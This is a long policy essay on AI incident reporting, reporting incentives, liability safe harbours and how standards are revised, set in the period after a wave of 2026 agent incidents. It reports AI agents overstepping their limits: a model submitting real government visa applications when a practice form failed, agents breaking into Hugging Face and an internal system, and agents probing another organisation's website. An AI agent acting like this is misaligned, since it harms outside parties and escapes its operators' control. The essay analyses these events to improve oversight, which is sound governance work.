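In October, Anthropic disclosed a real version of the hotel case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

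Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published an account the next day. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that companies had to disclose such incidents and remedy the harm as a matter of national security. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said a reporting process still had to be developed. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that mandatory reporting was under consideration. The October declaration is therefore best read as strong political pressure, which may be enough to make companies report if they want to stay on good terms with the administration.

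In *White House's AI task force gets to work*, Gold (2026) counts the task force's 120 days from 15 October, when it adopted its charter. Its recommendations would then be due on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if the period began when President Trump created the task force on 4 October. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing how AI companies will notify the government. The charter calls for a review of existing federal reporting mechanisms and improvements under existing legal authority, and it allows an extension, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

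On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, CNA reported. The members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Accounts conflict on who would get liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer AI-powered attacks. The official statement summarised by CNA fits Geller's version better, but relief for victims would do little to get a developer to report its own agents.

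By early December, the task force had still not announced what developers must report, to which office or by when. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. These controls should help them notice when a model enters systems unexpectedly, but none of these deadlines covers reporting such an event to the government.

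### Congress and the states

No federal statute yet requires frontier developers in general to report control incidents. The November House bill for a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board must pass before the current Congress ends in early January, or its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more willing to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for other measures. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which means winning over up to 40 House Republicans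 and 11 Senate Republicans. A narrow reporting duty seems more likely to attract that many than a broad safety law.

*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations on 18 November for further legislation to close what the state calls a federal oversight gap. The recommendations include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may already let developers comply with federal rules or guidance instead of the state's reporting duty, if the federal version is at least roughly as strict. The task force could therefore spare companies a duplicate report without a new act of Congress if it publishes a standard that California accepts.

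## What makes people and companies report candidly?

A reporting duty depends on someone who knows about an incident deciding to report it. Outsiders often can't tell that an incident happened, so a company can consider how a report might hurt it before deciding whether to file one. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, those details could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Rivals may use them too, and much of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies, which can fix the same fault before it hurts them.

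### Two companies that both stay silent

Take two travel companies whose booking agents have each had an incident that the other doesn't know about. Reporting would cost a company €4 million in legal claims and lost customers. It would bring the company €1 million, perhaps because outsiders help find the cause, and save the other company €5 million by letting it prevent the same failure. The invented payoffs, in millions of euros, are:

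| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A +2, B +2 | A −3, B +5 |
| A stays silent | A +5, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

A is €3 million better off staying silent whether or not B reports, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and gain nothing, although each would gain €2 million if both reported.

A fine for concealment would change this if its expected value were more than €3 million. If the authorities discover one concealed incident in five, the fine itself has to exceed €15 million. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting from €4 million to less than €1 million would work without any fine. If protection only halved the cost to €2 million, adding a fine of just over €5 million would be enough at the same rate of discovery.

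Fines for concealment work best alongside a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company could avoid them by never searching its logs for incidents. Companies that deal with each other for years might also report incidents to each other without a legal requirement, since each would want to keep receiving the other's reports. But a company can only retaliate against another for not reporting an incident if it learns that the incident happened.

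### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data. Each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. When a firm shares half its security information, half its spending also helps the other firm. The model assumes that firms are risk-neutral, that a breach costs a fixed amount, and that neither firm profits from the other's breaches.

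In the simplest version of the model, a euro of spending shared by a partner protects a firm as much as a euro of its own. Suppose each firm would spend €100,000 alone. If an enforceable agreement makes both share half of their spending, each spends about €67,000 and gets the other €33,000 of protection from its partner. Both are as secure as before for a third less money. If one firm then stops sharing, it can cut its own spending to €50,000, while its partner must again spend €100,000. Both firms have this incentive to stop, and Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything.

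Firms in the model hold back information even though sharing it brings no lawsuits or bad press. They do so because a partner that receives more information spends less on its own security, which leaves less to learn from that partner. Under these assumptions, legal protection alone would not get firms to share. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy. That would align the firms' interests, but the group would have to verify every loss, and they assume that everyone knows how spending affects each firm's risk.

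Enforced sharing always lowers the firms' total costs in the model, but it can make them less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm's total costs still fall, but the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, which matters a great deal when an AI agent breaks into someone else's servers.

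Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. In their model, two firms selling similar products choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set prices. Shared information may leak and drive customers away. This worry is realistic, since a software company cut ties with CERT in 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability details to third parties. But customers in the model also trust a firm more when it receives information from its rival.

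Under these conditions, if one firm shares more, the other shares more and spends more on security. Firms also share more if they are large or if their products are close substitutes, because the extra demand helps them avoid a price war. However, the result is partly built into the model, because one assumption is that the first bit of sharing gains more through customers' trust than it loses through leaks. If a rival's sharing reduced demand for a firm's own product, neither firm would share anything.

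The two models therefore differ on whether one firm's openness encourages the other's. The disclosures of summer 2026 fit the second model slightly better, because Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and Meta made its disclosure a week after Anthropic's. But the companies may simply have feared that someone else would expose them. It is also unclear whether customers trust AI companies more after such news. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. If he is right, careful companies should want all companies to report.

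### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

A company can only report what its staff notice and pass on. In the hotel case, the engineer reading the logs might realise that she had set up the machine herself. Safety specialists recommend a "just culture", in which an employer punishes recklessness but not honest errors. If she copied the settings from another project without knowing that they included internet access, she made an error, and her manager should correct the settings. If she knew the connection was against the rules but left it because isolating the machine would take an afternoon, that is much closer to recklessness. One common test is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same.

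Honest errors seem to be far more common than deliberate or reckless acts. *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting & Assessment* (2006), guidance for European air traffic services, states that these make up only a very small proportion of unsafe acts. An employer that threatens everyone to deter the few people who commit them may lose most of its reports.

Denmark changed its aviation law for this reason. In 2000, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. Pilots had a reporting system, but journalists could request their reports and prosecutors could use them. A law that took effect in August 2001 made three changes:

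- pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports must report listed events, and can be fined if they don't;
- anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse;
- investigators must keep reports confidential, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

Denmark presented its results to an international conference two years later. According to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports of operational events, the kind pilots had filed under the old system, rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 2,500 concerned flight operations and about 870 concerned air traffic. The air traffic reports included a type of event that people had not reported before. Many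 reports described situations that could have put an aircraft or vehicle on a runway by mistake, and the authority and air traffic services acted on them.

The Danish figures can't show how much of the rise came from immunity, because the law introduced the duty to report, immunity and confidentiality together. They also come from the authority that ran the system, and they count reports rather than accidents. Some other evidence for confidentiality comes from an article in PSQH, a patient safety magazine. It says that every system that became confidential received many more reports, and that reporting fell or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported. The Belgian air traffic provider skeyes, which follows just culture principles, says in *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored* that it had 2,029 reports in 2025, 20 times as many as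 15 years earlier, though a rise over so many years could have several causes.

What people report may matter more than how often they report. *Reporting culture*, by the Finnish regulator Traficom, observes that people start by reporting other people's faults, and report their own only once their organisation has some form of just culture. An AI company might likewise receive many reports about a contractor's test machines and very few about its own.

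The Danish law also makes it risky not to report. If a controller's mistake brings two aircraft too close, the pilot has to report it, so the controller can't count on nobody finding out, and he is protected only if he reports it too. An AI law could copy this by requiring both the developer and the outside evaluator to report an agent's escape, and protecting each only if it reports.

### Employees who go outside the company

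Employees can raise the chance that a concealed incident comes out. In the example of the two travel companies, if this chance rose from 20% to 60%, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile without legal protection would fall from €15 million to €5 million.

AI companies have sometimes made it hard for employees to speak up. Until 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and said it had never enforced them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for anonymous ways to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not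 yet regulated.

California's SB 53 provides some of the conditions for candid reporting. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to a manager with authority over the matter, the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and inform senior management every quarter.

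These protections would do little for the engineer in the hotel case. One rejected booking change is far from a catastrophic risk, and if she worked for an outside evaluator, SB 53 would probably not cover her at all. The EU's whistleblower directive does protect contractors' staff, and it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But it may not cover an event that breaches no rule, so companies still need internal channels for near misses.

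An internal channel can also fail if nobody acts on the reports. OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company didn't stop the tests in time.

### Researchers who test someone else's model

Outside researchers found several of the 2026 incidents, but the law protects them unevenly. Some, such as those who found agents' messages on a public wiki, need no permission. A researcher who wants to reproduce the behaviour usually needs an account with the developer, and the developer can close it.

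In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests whether a model deceives its users. In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

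Such promises need limits. Trajectory Labs was also doing safety research when its agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website. A developer that consents to tests of its own model can't consent on behalf of everyone whose website the model might reach.

### Should a company get immunity for reporting?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that spares a reporter some penalties if it meets stated conditions. Supporters expect it to bring earlier and fuller reports. GovAI recommends trying it, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested it could help reveal risks early enough for others to act. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, companies and insurers facing liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It finds signs of this in cyber insurance and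 sees no reason AI should be different.

People disagree about how large the legal risk is. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could invite litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replied that good reporting reduces the risk, because a company that learned from other companies' incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. Her argument works for companies that acted on the lessons, but a company that ignored a warning would have created evidence against itself.

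Critics fear that companies will use reports to gain immunity. A safeguard might cost €3 million and remove a 10% chance of an incident that would bring €50 million in claims. The expected claims are €5 million, so the company should install it. If a prompt report cancelled the claims, the company could leave out the safeguard and plan to report any incident promptly. Pilots have much less reason to make this calculation, because they rarely profit from a mistake and may die from it.

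Aviation also has a way to detect incidents that pilots don't report. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that US pilots receive, and notes that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft does without a report. Nobody has a comparable view of what happens inside an AI company. Immunity is most useful to a company that expects to be caught, so offering it without independent detection may attract few reports of the incidents that are easiest to hide.

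### Protecting the report without excusing the conduct

One design protects the report but not the underlying facts. If the travel company reported the 14 cancelled rooms, the guests could not use the report in court, but they could still sue using booking records and the agent's logs. In the €50 million example, victims could still bring their claims, so the safeguard would still be worth buying. But victims can't sue if they don't know what happened, so the company would also have to notify them.

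Legal protection for a report is hard to design because the report can lead people to other evidence. The protection is worth little if plaintiffs can read the report and then demand exactly the logs it mentions. But if the law bars everything derived from the report, a company might report quickly to put the evidence out of reach. A sensible compromise would be to keep the report from plaintiffs but let them demand the logs as if the report didn't exist. Reporting would then carry less legal risk but still some, so this approach would probably need a penalty for concealment as well.

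A second approach is to exclude reckless conduct, as Denmark does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which companies can receive lower penalties or immunity if they find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. This answers much of the critics' concern, but it is hard to predict what a court will call reckless. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, which a court could see as an honest misjudgement or as something worse. If a company's lawyers can't tell in advance how a court will see its conduct, they may advise it to say nothing.

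A law could reduce the uncertainty by listing specific exclusions, such as destroying logs, hiding an earlier incident or restarting a test before making a promised repair. Excluding every serious incident would be a mistake unless somebody else investigates those cases. Aviation can exclude accidents from its reporting schemes because independent investigators investigate them, but AI has no such investigators yet.

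The third option is to publish lessons without names. In a CircleID article responding to the Linux Foundation's SAFE scheme, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. He argues that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Anonymous lessons help engineers at other companies, but they don't let customers or voters judge who was responsible.

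These designs fit together fairly well. An authority could protect the text of reports filed promptly, withdraw that protection for listed misconduct, publish every lesson, and name the company when its agents harm outsiders. A pilot should measure whether companies then report a larger share of their incidents. Inspectors could check this by comparing the reports with a sample of logs.

### The 2015 Act and its deadline

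In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sharing of some security information but not the conduct behind it. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from, and "defensive measures". According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act shields companies from antitrust claims and some other liability when they share this information, and exempts it from freedom-of-information laws. Sharing also doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, and the law limits how federal agencies can use what they receive.

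The Act would probably protect Hugging Face if it shared the technical traces of July's break-in. It would not excuse OpenAI for the break-in. It also probably wouldn't cover a report that a training run had rewarded a model for probing outside systems, because that describes a cause in training rather than a threat to a network. For AI developers, the Act therefore protects only part of what a useful incident report contains.

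The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It first lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress restored it in November. It lapsed again briefly until Congress renewed it on 3 February 2026, a renewal that Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill then extended it from September to December.

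The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. That is weak evidence against the value of legal protection, because companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. Industry groups still consider the Act essential, and told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and patch vulnerabilities, depends on it.

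A longer renewal has bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held it up over free speech concerns. The House has included a renewal through 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that the defence bill is in doubt because of disputes over the war with Iran and the size of the budget.

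On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the text was not yet public. If the package keeps the House provision, companies will have these protections for another nine years. If Congress passes only a funding bill, the Act will lapse again unless that bill extends it. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a later renewal easier.

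## How does a finding become a revised security standard?

Investigators can establish why an agent reached a live website, but the standard stays the same until someone decides what it should require. In the hotel case, they might trace the event to copied settings that nobody had to check. A standards body could then ban outside connections on test machines or require a second person to check each one. It could also change nothing, because the standard already calls for isolation. To choose well, it has to settle several questions that are easy to skip after an alarming event.

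### From a finding to an amendment

Copying settings may be one company's bad habit, in which case the standard doesn't need to change. Before amending it, the standards body could ask other evaluators to check for connected test machines. But a small survey can't rule out a general problem. If ten randomly chosen evaluators check and none finds a connected machine, as many as a quarter of all evaluators could still have one.

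If the cause is general, the next step is to find out which requirement failed. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. For example, the law might require adequate security and the standard isolated test machines, while no procedure explains how to check isolation. Making the standard stricter would then do little, because the testers already believed their machines complied.

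The right response also depends on whether the requirement was missing, vague, ignored or useless:

| What investigators find | In the hotel case | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Nobody had to isolate test machines | Write one |
| A vague requirement | Testers took "isolated" to mean that the agent had no password for the live site | Define the term and say how to test for it |
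| A requirement that people ignored | Testers skipped the check because it took an afternoon | Make the check easier, or enforce it |
| A requirement that people followed without success | The network filter was on but let the request through | Replace the requirement |

People can easily mistake an ignored rule for a missing one. The FAA already required a yearly review of the helicopter routes near Reagan National, so a second rule requiring reviews would have changed nothing. The situation in the last row may become common with AI agents. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can also act through other tools and connected services, ExecutiveGov reports.

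The body then has to check whether its proposed change would have prevented the event. A reminder to check the settings probably wouldn't have helped a tester who thought they were fine, but a machine that starts without a connection would have. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in finance, treats near misses as one source of policy changes. It proposes testing each change in a sandbox, on historical data or by replaying past events. Adopting the change requires evidence, approval from whoever is responsible for the policy, a check that it hasn't broken something else, and a plan for reversing it.

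A draft rule that cuts every connection could break a lot, because some tests need the live web. Evaluators might move all of those tests to one shared machine, which would then be a bigger hazard than the separate machines were. Asking a few evaluators to try the rule for a month would probably reveal such problems.

Finally, the amendment should state what it is meant to achieve and when someone will check. Suppose evaluators normally report eight stray connections a year and the new rule is meant to halve that. Even if the rule did nothing, there would be a 10% chance of four or fewer reports in the first year. Over two years, when 16 reports would be normal, the chance of eight or fewer is only 2%. It is therefore reasonable to wait two years before judging the rule by the number of reports, although inspectors could find out much sooner whether evaluators had disconnected their machines.

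### A quick order, then a slower amendment

Answering these questions takes months, and the machines stay connected in the meantime. A regulator can therefore issue a temporary directive first, much like an emergency airworthiness directive in aviation, and later replace it with an amendment that people have had time to test.

Suppose the finding arrives on 1 March. On 4 March, the regulator orders evaluators to disconnect every test machine unless a named manager approves the connection. The order expires on 31 August. Until then, a working group collects the exceptions that managers approved, tries several wordings and publishes a draft for comment. The amendment takes effect on 1 September, with a review two years later.

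The temporary order should remove the danger as far as possible, because nobody has yet established how well people will cope with it. Disconnecting a machine, for example, doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. The first directive on the Boeing 737 MAX left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to respond correctly.

An expiry date ends a rule unless someone renews it, while a review date leaves the rule in force unless someone changes it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends both kinds of clause so that obsolete rules don't survive through inertia. Expiry suits a temporary order, because the regulator wrote it on little evidence. But protection can lapse because the people responsible were busy or couldn't agree, as happened to the US law on sharing cyber threat information. Allowing one extension, with published reasons, would reduce that risk.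 A review date is safer for an amendment that probably prevents serious harm.

A rule can also become outdated before its review date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that every governance document should state the conditions under which it stops being valid. The paper takes the idea from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, which defines which changes require a company to have a tool approved again. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show the certifier that a change is harmless. A rule on test machines might likewise require a new review whenever agents gain a new way to communicate with the outside world.

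The US government's response to the 2026 incidents has two parts, neither of them binding. NIST, NSA and CISA published version 1.0 of their incident response practices on 16 October, 87 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Members of a NIST task group on agents commented on the text, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST is separately revising its general guide to incident response, much more slowly.

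### Five reports in a quarter

Most reports are too minor to justify a review on their own, so a regulator needs a rule for when several together justify one. Suppose evaluators report an average of two stray connections a quarter, and five or more in a quarter start a review. If the reports are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k reports is e^−2 × 2^k / k!. The chances of zero to four reports add up to about 95%, so a review would start in about 5% of quarters even if nothing had changed.

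If the true rate rises to six a quarter, the same formula with a mean of six gives a 71% chance of at least five reports. The regulator would miss the rise in the first quarter 29% of the time. Other thresholds give different results:

| Reports needed to start a review | False alarms, when the rate is still 2 | Average time between false alarms | Chance of a review per quarter, when the rate is 6 | Average wait after the rise |
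|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% of quarters | 9 months | 94% | 3.2 months |
| 4 | 14% | 21 months | 85% | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 5% | 4.7 years | 71% | 4.2 months |
| 6 | 1.7% | 15 years | 55% | 5.4 months |
| 7 | 0.5% | 55 years | 39% | 7.6 months |

Raising the threshold from five to seven almost eliminates false alarms, but it delays the review by more than three months, during which about seven more reports would arrive. If a review occupies two people for a week, a false alarm every 21 months wastes little time, so four may be the better threshold. Six might be better if each review disrupts the whole industry.

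The rule is poor at catching small changes. If the rate rises from two to three, a threshold of five starts a review in only 18% of quarters, and the average wait is 16 months. False alarms also add up across categories, so a regulator watching 20 like this one should expect about one every quarter. As with near misses, one faulty machine or a greater willingness to report can push up the count. The trigger should therefore start a short inquiry into what changed, and only the inquiry should lead to a new rule.

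Some events should bypass the count. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, and waiting for four more cases would have been unreasonable. By the same arithmetic, if people expect such an event once in 20 years, the chance of seeing one in any given quarter is about 1.2%, so a single case is stronger evidence of a change than five stray connections.

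*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of AI developers, evaluators and regulators, has a similar design. Its regulator has three levels of response, triggered when the incident rate passes 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. In one mode, the regulator must wait between three and ten rounds before repeating most interventions, but it can open an emergency investigation immediately after a critical incident. The simulation illustrates how thresholds, waiting periods and emergency exceptions fit together, but it can't show that real regulators would use them well. In practice, the regulator should define a critical incident beforehand by the limit that an agent crossed, because otherwise incidents may be classed as critical based on how much press coverage they receive.

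### 1.7 million reports and little change

Health care shows that an organisation can collect incident reports for years without changing much. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2016) examined why incident reporting, which hospitals had borrowed from aviation, was disappointing them. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to a national system run by Britain's National Health Service. Hospitals already knew that patients fall, so they probably learned little from most of these reports. Macrae observes that repeated reports of the same event suggest a strong culture of reporting but a poor culture of learning.

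According to Macrae, health care copied the visible part of aviation's system, the collection of reports. Airlines had decades of experience in investigating serious events, and they used reports mainly as a prompt to investigate. Hospitals built databases and forms, then tried to increase the number of reports. "We collect too much and do too little," Macrae concludes. He recommends specific reporting criteria that change as risks change, plus a catch-all category for unexpected events. He also wants an independent safety team to handle the reports, and managers to account for the improvements they made rather than the number of incidents.

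Macrae also warns that counts of reports are a very poor measure of safety. This makes the trigger rule a poor way to grade companies, but a regulator can still use it to decide where to look. Using it for both purposes can make it less useful for each. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems meant for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually require opposite designs.

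Macrae's article argues from experience, and he had advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended a national investigator for patient safety, but others describe similar problems. An article summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) describes local and national systems as overwhelmed by reports and weak at producing recommendations, and suggests concentrating on learning within each provider. In a later review, Sehgal calls the impact of reporting systems mixed and lists a lack of sustainable change among the barriers.

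Large collections of reports can still be useful if somebody reads them. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, comes from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. The group agrees that just seeking more reports is undesirable. All this evidence is about disappointing change in practice, and it doesn't show how many patients would have been hurt without the reporting systems. For AI regulators, the evidence suggests hiring investigators before widening the duty to report.

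### Planned adaptive regulation

When a regulator first writes a rule, it can also commit to re-examining the policy from scratch later and to systematically gathering new evidence for that review. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that do both.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 US federal initiatives to revise existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. They dropped more than half because nobody could confirm that the initiatives had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of those dropped were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, and some gathered evidence but did not use it to change rules. The US highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on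 how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

Of the five programmes that remained, the most developed covers air pollution, where Congress requires a new scientific review of each health standard every five years. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summarise the research, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a change. For fine particles, Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The standard first covered visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to more illness. It may be the US government's most valuable rule. By the estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, clean air rules provide about three quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation,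 and particles account for 90% of that share, or about two thirds of the total.

The programme has often missed its deadlines, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. Its reviews have relaxed some standards and tightened others.

The other four work differently:

- In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents as they happen, and by one count the authorities have carried out over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations in all forms of transport.
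- The Food and Drug Administration watches for side effects after it approves a drug. This was a weak system, because a busy doctor had to suspect the drug and take the trouble to report it. After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, an expert panel proposed a full review of every new drug after five years on the market.
- Expert panels update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients for people. They did so about every five years until steady funding ended in 1995, and since then they have needed a new group of sponsors each time.
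- Similar panels revise the nutrient requirements of about 30 kinds of animals, and their funding has also declined.

In all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. Where McCray and colleagues could trace a programme's origin, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it. Agencies have understandable reasons to resist. A rule that may soon disappear is hard to enforce, frequent changes can look like weakness, and staff who already lack money for new rules don't want to reopen old ones. Companies may also prefer a bad but stable rule to one that keeps changing and disrupting their plans.

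The survey shows that planned adaptation is feasible, but not that it produces better rules, because McCray and colleagues selected the five programmes for their procedures and did not compare their results with those of ordinary regulation. Interest has since spread to newer technologies. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of an International Risk Governance Council conference, covers self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

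The nutrition panels are probably the most useful warning for a standard on AI test machines. A review date does little unless there is also a budget for finding out how often agents escape the machines, and someone independent to collect the evidence.

### From seven months to twenty years

The intervals between versions of real documents differ enormously:

| Document | Versions | Interval |
|---|---|---|
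| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025, September 2025 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023, April 2025 | 16 months |
| ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security | 2013, 2022 | 9 years |
| NIST SP 800-61, on incident response | August 2012, April 2025 | 12 years 8 months |
| NIST SP 800-100, a security handbook for executives | 2006, draft in October 2026 | 20 years so far |

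A company can revise its own safety framework as soon as its managers agree, and the new version may be less strict. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California now requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

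Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss involving their own or a similar model can be such a reason. So after the Hugging Face break-in, another signatory with a similar model might have had to reassess its framework even though its own agents had caused no incident. The AI Act sets no fixed interval for revising the Code itself.

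The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each standard at least every five years, but it can decide to keep the text as it is. Writing a new standard commonly takes about three years because national bodies have to comment and vote. Companies certified under the 2013 version of ISO/IEC 27001 had until October 2025 to move to the 2022 version, so a lesson from 2019 could have taken six years to reach some of them.

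Most of the long gap between the last two versions of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, passed before NIST released a public draft. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) finished the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, exactly a year after that draft. The revision was barely a year old when NIST began to consider changing it for AI. At the May workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which example incidents should motivate new guidance. By mid-autumn, the security executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that four developers had disclosed since July.

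NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November, almost six months after the event. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 among the main tasks ahead. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, and that the plan sets no deadlines. If NIST released a draft in early 2027 and took as long to finalize it as it did last time, the final text would appear in early 2028.

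Some of this slowness is useful, because the more than 400 people who took part in the workshop could point out problems that a small group would have missed. But the delay is a strong reason to keep detailed requirements for agents in short documents that NIST can replace quickly, and only lasting principles in the main guide.

### Do rules pile up after alarming events?

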